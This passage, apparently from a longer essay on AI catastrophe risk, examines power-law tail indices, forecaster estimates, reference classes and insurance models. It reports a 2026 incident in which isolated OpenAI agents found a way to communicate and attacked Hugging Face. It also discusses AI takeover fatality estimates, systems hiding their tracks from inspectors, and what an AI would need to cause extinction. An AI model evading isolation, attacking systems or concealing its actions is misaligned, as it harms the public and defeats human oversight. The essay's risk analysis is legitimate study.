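Grilo has also used power laws to argue that high estimates of extinction risk are incoherent. One critic gave a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance of extinction from AI, which Grilo combined into a 6% chance of extinction within a decade. Power laws fitted to battle deaths have an average tail index of 1.6. With that index, a 6% chance of extinction implies a 239% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity, which is impossible.

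The critic replied that a power law does not apply because superintelligent AI would probably kill either everyone or nobody. The critic added that even someone 99% confident in the power law should get most of their estimate from the alternatives. If they assign the remaining 1% to a model with a 30% chance of extinction, that model alone contributes 0.3%, which is 75 times Grilo's 0.004%. Grilo responded that power laws, if anything, overestimate extinction risk, because the tails for wars and epidemics fall faster at high death tolls.

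### The tail index that forecasters imply

The disagreement is about how often a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. Many forecasters have given probabilities for both. Tamay (2021), in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, collected forecasts from Metaculus and later updated them. A catastrophe there means a fall in the world population of at least 10% within five years. Near-extinction means that the fall also reaches at least 95% within 25 years. If a power law connects the two points and both probabilities are small,

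α = ln(probability of catastrophe / probability of near-extinction) / ln(95/10).

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a similar pair of questions. Its participants included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", most of whom had a strong record on short-term questions. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so the denominator becomes ln 10. The tail indices in the last column are calculated from the medians or pooled forecasts, because the forecasters did not give any.

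| Forecast | Lose at least 10% of humanity | Extinction or near-extinction | Implied tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, June 2022: AI by 2100 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 0.30 |
| Metaculus, June 2022: nuclear war by 2100 | 1.87% | 0.06% | 1.5 |
| Metaculus, September 2023: AI by 2100 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 0.27 |
| Metaculus, September 2023: nuclear war by 2100 | 2.86% | 0.06% | 1.7 |
| Tournament, AI experts: AI by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 0.6 |
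| Tournament, superforecasters: AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.75 |
| Tournament, superforecasters: AI by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 2 |
| Tournament, superforecasters: nuclear war by 2100 | 4% | about 0.04% | about 2 |

In the 2022 Metaculus forecasts, about half of AI catastrophes end in near-extinction, compared with 1 in 31 nuclear catastrophes. The superforecasters in the tournament thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only about a tenth as likely to kill nearly everyone. Their implied tail index for AI falls from 2 for the period to 2030 to 0.75 for the period to 2100. They apparently expected later AI systems to be more likely to cause a catastrophe and the catastrophes to be more severe, which conflicts with the assumption that the tail doesn't change over time.

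Metaculus has also asked directly how likely an AI catastrophe is to kill at least 95% of humanity, given that it kills at least 10%. A more recent median forecast was 50%, which implies a tail index of 0.31. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from 15% to 87.5%, which corresponds to indices from 0.84 down to 0.06. The critic who expected AI to kill everyone or nobody gave about a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction, which implies an index of about 0.01.

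Any two probabilities define a line, so an implied index is no evidence that forecasters believe in a power law. Their forecasts for smaller disasters suggest that they don't. At a constant rate, the 25% forecast for the period before 2032 implies about three AI malfunctions with at least 1,000 deaths by 2100. The 2023 forecast implies 0.06 catastrophes with at least 800 million deaths. The index between these two points is about 0.29, compared with 0.75 between 100 and 1,000 deaths. The comparison is rough because the questions and respondents differ. Still, the curve flattens as the death toll rises, whereas the curves for plane crashes and wars steepen. One would expect this flattening if forecasters think the worst AI disasters have a separate cause, like the dragon-kings of Sornette and colleagues.

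It also explains why Grilo's extrapolation is so far below the direct forecasts. In September 2023, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of near-extinction from AI at 3.39%, about 850 times Grilo's figure for extinction from a malfunction.

Forecasters have little incentive to predict extinction accurately, because nobody could collect a reward for being right. Commenters on Tamay's post quoted a Metaculus user who half-jokingly suggested that the best strategy was to give the lowest possible probability. Others replied that few users would care about their score in 2100. A bias against predicting extinction would make every implied index too high, but it wouldn't by itself explain the gap between AI and nuclear war.

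Prediction markets have similar problems. *The curve of AI death* proposes a power law as the starting point for markets on AI death tolls, but says the true curve may be "spikier". It also warns that prices on extinction behave more like opinion polls. At one point, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 but only 55% for at least 1,000. No severity distribution can produce these estimates, because every disaster with at least 10,000 deaths also has at least 1,000.

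### Borrowed tails and critical thresholds

Another approach is to borrow a distribution from a similar technology. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the example of a company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Each step has a distribution of errors or delays. When AI takes over a step, the new distribution mixes ordinary delays with a few extreme ones, much as the two-regime model mixes ordinary and runaway accidents. Records of older machines can supply the ordinary part. The extreme part is heavy-tailed, and Perrier suggests that experts choose its shape and the chance of an extreme failure, then revise both as data arrive.

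In one of Perrier's simulations, using AI for all three steps cut the chance that the total delay or cost exceeded 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. Perrier concludes that AI tends to improve the average while making the tail heavier. But Perrier assumed the heavier tail. The general shapes of the ordinary distributions came from earlier research, while Perrier chose the parameters for illustration, including a 2% chance of extreme failure. One of the extreme distributions is also oddly mild, giving the AI forecaster an average error of 3.7 percentage points when it fails, compared with about 8 when it works normally.

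The method is most useful for ordinary losses, where experts soon have enough data to correct a bad guess. For extreme losses, the answer depends almost entirely on the expert's choice. Changing the index of the extreme part from 1 to 0.5 makes a delay of at least a million times the threshold 1,000 times more likely. Data from thousands of normal days in the warehouse would do little to show which index is right.

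Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the tail from a mechanism. Suppose a quantity a varies at random, such as the computing power behind a system or the intensity of an attack on it. Below a critical value c the system is safe. Above it the system jumps to a new state and causes a loss

y = k(a − c)^q.

If q is positive, the loss grows as a moves further past the threshold, and

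P(Y ≥ y) = P(a ≥ c + (y/k)^(1/q)).

The loss then has a power-law tail only if a has one, so it has none if a follows a normal distribution. If a has tail index γ, the loss has tail index γ/q. In Perrier's main example, where the loss is proportional to the system's state, q is ½, so the loss has index 2γ and a lighter tail than a.

If q = −r, with r positive, the loss is greatest just past the threshold. A loss of at least y then requires a to exceed c by at most (k/y)^(1/r). For large y, the probability of such a loss is roughly the density of a at c times (k/y)^(1/r), so the tail index is 1/r for almost any distribution of a. This mechanism can create a heavy tail, but it requires a system barely past the threshold to do almost unlimited harm and a system far past it to do little.

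Perrier's theorem treats the two cases as one. It assumes that every value of a beyond c plus a margin that shrinks to zero produces an arbitrarily large loss. The probability of a loss greater than y would then stay near the probability of crossing the threshold, however large y became, whereas under a power law it would keep falling toward zero. Perrier uses no data and does not say what a would measure in a real AI system. The argument shows that thresholds can produce heavy tails under certain assumptions, but it gives no reason to expect a particular tail index.

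### Expert scenarios and insurance

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that experts imagine catastrophes in detail before anyone assigns probabilities to them. The proposal is modeled on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from a specific attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. In one of the paper's AI scenarios, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the subway shuts down.

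One team would write such scenarios, and separate underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and how much it would cost. These estimates, which are much like the accident rate and severity distribution for reactors, then go into a model in which losses arrive as random jumps. Observed events can inform the estimates, but for catastrophes that have never happened, both the rate and the size of the loss come from judgment.

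The model used by Carpenter and colleagues also excludes the heaviest tails. It assumes that the average loss is finite and that a moment-generating function yields all the moments, which requires every moment to be finite. (The first moment is the mean, and the second is the average of the squared loss.) A power law with tail index α has infinite moments from order α upward, so the model can include a power law only if losses have an upper limit. This restriction matters more for a whole category of risk than for a single scenario such as an attack on twenty subway cars, where losses have a natural limit.

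In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI systems that act with little supervision, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that an index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

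The worst losses from AI appear to be growing. Trout and colleagues give examples ranging from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blamed false claims by Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Several families have also sued AI companies over deaths. Trout and colleagues conclude that the losses "could become heavy-tailed" if developers and insurers do little to control the worst risks.

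Record losses can grow without the tail getting heavier. If the number of incidents quadruples and the distribution of losses stays the same, the largest loss will be about four times as large at α = 1 and sixteen times as large at α = 0.5. The examples show a much bigger increase, but they are a few well-known cases rather than a sample. They also concern recent AI products, whereas the AI Incident Database already included deaths from other kinds of AI systems.

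The better argument is that AI losses may be strongly correlated. Three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so a single defect could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. An insurer could learn little about such an event from a record of separate claims. The market share comes from data, but estimates of how many systems would fail together, and at what cost, still depend on judgment.

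Cyber insurers face a similar problem. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) uses the procedure of Clauset and colleagues to test whether cyber losses follow a power law rather than a lognormal or a power law with an exponential cutoff. It describes the lognormal as declining fastest. That can be true over a limited range, but at large enough losses the power law with a cutoff always declines faster than the lognormal, so the ranking would mislead anyone who extended the curves to extreme losses.

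Insurance claims are unlikely to supply the missing data. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to cover some AI catastrophes that cause less than $50 billion in losses but almost none that cause more, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism or a loss of control over advanced systems. They propose special arrangements for these larger risks, including a mutual insurer for AI developers and government backing. The providers would have to set prices without a record of comparable losses.

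## Whether an AI catastrophe belongs with past accidents

An insurer without a record of comparable losses has to use a record of other losses, and those for dams, refineries and reactors are among the longest available. Using them for AI relies on the third premise, that AI accidents come from the same severity distribution as past accidents or from a similar one. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can test this premise by fitting curves. The dispute is about which past events an AI catastrophe would resemble, and whether the resemblance is close enough to support a probability estimate.

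### The case for starting from the record

People tend to estimate the chance of something new better if they first look up how often similar things have happened. Freitas-Groff cites a 1993 essay in which Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that this "outside view" is much more likely to be realistic than reasoning from the details of the case. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Base rates often feel wrong even when they work well, so the feeling that AI is a special case is weak evidence that it is one. Steinhardt adds that stories about the future are usually too specific to be probable and tend to follow a single chain of causes, whereas most historical catastrophes had several.

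AI also resembles older hazardous technologies in that fallible organizations run it and rely on safeguards that sometimes fail. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which OpenAI gave outside investigators access to the agents' records. Industrial accidents often involve a barrier with an unnoticed gap. Nuclear power was once new too, and the costs of its accidents turned out to have a heavy tail.

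Some claims about future AI can also be checked against the past. A common argument is that a superintelligent system would seek resources and try to preserve itself, whatever its goals. Freitas-Groff points out that if this is true of intelligent beings in general, existing ones should behave this way too.

### Whether each side picks the class that suits it

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the past cases that favor its own view. Freitas-Groff's estimates show how much the choice matters. The table lists four of the classes, with the range and weighted average of the estimates for a fifty-year period.

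| Reference class | What the estimate measures | Range | Average | Reason to use it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | Most arguments about superhuman AI are about intelligence in general | Biological extinctions may have different causes |
| Other proposed threats to humanity | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | It reflects how hard humans are to wipe out | Asteroids and supernovas have no goals |
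| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | AI clearly fits | Which inventions count is subjective |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | Data are available | A faulty car is very unlike a misaligned AI |

The row for inventions shows that even people who agree on the class can get different answers. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate comes from a formula for events that have never occurred. With the starting assumption that Freitas-Groff uses, n inventions without an extinction give a probability of

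0.5/(n + 1)

for the next one. The low end of the range corresponds to about 81 separate inventions, and the high end to about 7 categories of invention. The history is the same in both cases, but grouping the inventions makes the risk ten times higher. Another common starting assumption, which gives 1/(n + 2), would double both figures.

Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. High estimates depend on comparing AI with humanity's effect on other animals, while low ones depend on comparing it with other proposed extinction threats. People can then argue about those comparisons, and Freitas-Groff offers the results as a starting point. This is a good answer to the charge that the method is useless, but the method is still imprecise. Different ways of combining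 the classes put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Steinhardt suggests choosing between classes by asking what the new thing shares with the causes of past catastrophes. Many technologies have appeared without killing 1% of humanity, so the fact that AI is a technology is no reason to expect it to do so. But AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly to new data, as pathogens do, and people can train them to coordinate, as armies do. By this standard, epidemics, wars and invasive species are better comparisons for the largest AI catastrophes than explosions and dam failures.

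### The exchange between Grilo and Dickens

Michael Dickens was the critic who rejected Grilo's power law, and their exchange shows how much depends on the reference class. Grilo attributed to Dickens a 6% chance of extinction, and divided it by 2.5% (0.1^1.6) to get the impossible 239% chance of losing a tenth of humanity. The 2.5% is the probability that an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity kills everyone, under a power law with a tail index (α) of 1.6.

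If such catastrophes could happen repeatedly, 239% would mean an expected 2.39 events in ten years. Under the Poisson formula, the chance of at least one would be 91%, which is very hard to believe but not impossible. For a single event, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, 239% is a contradiction because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Even if the event were certain to kill at least a tenth of humanity, the chance of extinction could not exceed 2.5%.

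The contradiction also depends on the index, which Grilo took from battle deaths within wars. The same 6% is coherent under other indices in the literature on wars.

| Tail index | Chance that a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity kills everyone | Chance of such a catastrophe, given a 6% chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Grilo) | 2.5% | 239% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.7 (Clauset and colleagues, wars) | 20% | 30% |
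| 0.41 (Hanson, wars) | 39% | 15% |

Dickens liked the model as a way of thinking but argued that it doesn't apply, because power laws often fit a mixture of many different kinds of events, whereas superintelligent AI is one kind of event that would probably kill everyone or nobody. Dickens could imagine exceptions, such as an AI bombing several cities after a country puts it in control of nuclear weapons, but put the chance of a catastrophe like that at about 1 in 1,000 over ten years.

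Grilo answered that a power law already overstates the risk of extinction because it ignores the size of the population, so a rise from 8 billion deaths to 16 billion is no less likely than a rise from 4 billion to 8 billion. But a limit on deaths does not by itself make extinction less likely. Under Hanson's hard ending, every event with more deaths under the power law than there are people in the world kills everyone. The chance of extinction falls only if the last survivors are harder to kill than the rest.

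Grilo and Dickens therefore disagree only about how to estimate the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone once it has killed a tenth of humanity. Grilo uses past wars and gets 2.5%, while Dickens relies on a view of how superintelligent AI would behave, and the two estimates above imply about 98%. Anyone who shares Dickens's view can consistently believe in a 6% chance of extinction, but that doesn't make 6% a good estimate, and Dickens had described the underlying numbers as off the cuff.

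### All or nothing

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, makes a stronger case for the all-or-nothing view. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of those with any deaths kill everyone aboard. Few kill around half, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do so. Levin thinks that, similarly, only a narrow range of AI capabilities and intentions would kill half of humanity. A well-behaved or well-contained system would kill few people, and one powerful enough to kill billions could probably kill everyone.

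Levin also argues that societies protect themselves well until their defenses fail. Hospitals keep deaths from an epidemic low until patients overwhelm them, and an army can shield civilians from massacre until it loses. People who saw that an AI's activities would kill them would fight back, so the AI would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of humanity, 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% that it leaves nobody or only a tiny remnant. If it kills at least 1%, the chance that it kills nearly everyone is therefore 78%. A power law with an index of 1.6 would put that chance at about 1 in 1,600.

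The claim about airliners seems to conflict with Tseng and colleagues' finding that, for a given type of plane, every toll up to its capacity is about equally likely. Both can be true, because a crash that kills everyone on a half-empty plane has a toll of half its capacity. All-or-nothing outcomes are also compatible with a power law. If each AI failure killed either nobody or everyone within its reach, and the reach varied from one hospital to a whole country, the death tolls could follow a power law. But the smaller failures would not show how often a failure reaches all of humanity.

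The analogy is weakest for the case that matters most, an event that kills everyone. Passengers die together because they are in the same plane, but the world's population is spread out. The epidemics and genocides that Levin gives as examples of sudden collapse have also nearly always left survivors.

Ryan Greenblatt argues against the all-or-nothing view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, Greenblatt expects that about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. Unlimited industrial expansion would kill everyone by default, for example by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually use, so even a slight preference for doing so might be enough. Greenblatt estimates a 70% chance that the systems would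 have such a preference and that it would be enough. Many people could still die in the takeover itself or in earlier failed attempts, especially if many rogue systems were competing.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, but even so they offer Grilo little support. They imply that a takeover that kills at least a tenth of humanity has at least a 25% chance of killing everyone, since every extinction also kills at least a tenth. That is ten times Grilo's figure and corresponds to a tail index of at most 0.6. Someone can therefore reject the all-or-nothing view and still think that the tail from past wars is far too light for an AI takeover.

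### How an AI catastrophe might differ from an accident

A system with goals could look for survivors, whereas a flood or an explosion kills only the people it happens to reach. Such a search would remove the main reason to expect the severity curve to fall near the world population. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes that his team studied whether an AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, and concluded that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The AI would also have to deal with communities that isolated themselves.

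According to Vermeer's team, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without people. These requirements support treating extinction by AI as different from an accident, but they also make it look difficult. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI in control could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors.

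The history of other species suggests that an AI might cause human extinction without aiming to. Predators rarely wipe out their prey, because their own numbers fall when prey becomes scarce. Steinhardt explains that early humans were an exception because they ate many kinds of food, so they could keep hunting a species as it disappeared. Between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about a third of mammals died out, compared with about 4% at the normal rate, and humans were probably a major cause. Likewise, an AI that could maintain its own power plants and factories would not depend on people. But people, unlike mammoths, could organize a defense, and hunting down those in remote places might not be worth the effort for an AI.

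Another proposed difference is that many copies of an AI system can fail together. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, about 10 will fail, and the chance of 100 or more is practically zero. If they all share one hidden defect, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail. The average is 10 failures a year in both cases, but a short record could easily miss the year in which every copy fails.

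The attack on Hugging Face supports this concern. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that the main model involved was an internal OpenAI model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Yet the agents did not all fail at once. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and most never posted on the message board that METR studied. Those that did influenced one another over several days, which is more like an epidemic than a shared defect. Older technologies also fail together at times, as the dams in Henan did in 1975, so AI differs from them in this respect only by degree. Companies could reduce the difference by using a variety of models and keeping them apart.

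The incident also bears on whether smaller failures will give warning of larger ones, as precursors do for nuclear reactors. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it feels more than halfway from the misbehavior known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra calls it a major warning shot but doubts that the next one will be as clear, because future systems could hide their tracks better. If AI systems can hide failures from inspectors, which a stuck valve cannot do, the number of recorded precursors might fall while the risk rises. However, "more than halfway" is a personal impression, and nobody has a tested model for estimating the probability of takeover from this incident, comparable to the safety assessments used for reactor precursors.

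Finally, the harm from a dam failure is limited by the water behind the dam, but harm from AI may have only worldwide physical limits. Vermeer's team judged that even all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not kill everyone. A few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases would be enough. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, but someone would have to make the gases without being stopped. Copies of an AI also need chips and electricity to run. These obstacles are more reassuring about extinction than about a civilization-scale catastrophe, since a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave billions alive.

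### Whether any reference class gives a usable number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no reference class fits an AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they place events on a spectrum by how well past cases predict them. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones, and car insurers might be off by 20% if they choose the wrong set of drivers. Elections and treaties are harder to predict, and extinction from AI is further from past experience than any of these. They specifically reject accidents with mass deaths as a reference class. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and a record of explosions is no evidence about either.

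They do accept extrapolation for asteroids, because physics links the energy of an impact to the amount of dust it would throw into the air. AI has neither a long record of smaller events of the same kind nor an established theory of how such events grow.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave an estimate at least a hundred times lower. The wording of the question can change estimates even more. titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median of 2% for the same risk. When the researchers asked some of them again, this time for odds in the form "1 in X" and with example odds such as those of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 30 million.

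Forecasters' track records cannot settle who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

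Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader, commenting on the essay, asks how they can be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain, and suggests that policies should also work well if the risk is high. Another notes that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single overall probability doesn't show.

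Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states as fact the now common view that nobody can calculate the odds. The philosopher Richard Chappell replies that people still have to act, and that ignoring a risk amounts to treating it as very small. His *X-Risk Agnosticism* recommends dividing one's confidence among several approaches, some of which rate the danger very high. Dickens made a similar argument against relying on Grilo's power law. Chappell considers anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable for all existential risks this century, but admits that the numbers are "basically made-up". In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that high stakes and uncertainty call for caution and research.

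titotal warns that this kind of modesty can lead to large errors. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might think it overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%, but the best scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Chappell's method has the same weakness, because the answer depends on how much weight the alarming models deserve.

However, a decision often doesn't require an exact probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and would cut the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe by a tenth. At $6 million per death, the value that Wheatley and colleagues used, 800 million deaths would be a loss of $4.8 quadrillion. The measure is worth its cost if the annual chance of the catastrophe is above 1 in 480,000. Chappell's range, spread evenly over a century, is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year, so the measure is worth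 its cost anywhere in that range. A measure that costs $1 trillion a year and halves the risk is worth its cost only if the annual chance is above 1 in 2,400, near the top of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive policies, because the decision then depends on a probability that nobody can justify.

### What accident tails can still inform

The differences between AI and older technologies matter much less for moderate accidents. A chemical plant's tanks hold the same amount of gas whether people or an AI system run the plant. Replacing the human operators may change how often accidents happen, but past accidents at similar plants remain a reasonable guide to how bad each one could be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also separates the two scales, with different questions for its panel about a smaller AI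 harm event and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

A company could use the record of past accidents to decide how much money to hold in reserve. To cover 99 out of every 100 accidents that cost more than $10 million, it would need $10 million × 100^(1/α) under a power law with index α. That is $460 million if α is 1.2, $1 billion if it is 1 and $3.2 billion if it is 0.8. The highest figure is seven times the lowest. That range is wide, but an insurer can work with it, unlike the ranges that come from extending a curve to human extinction.

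The calculation covers one accident at a time. If a hundred plants use the same AI model, an insurer would also have to test the model for shared defects or limit how many of those plants it insures.
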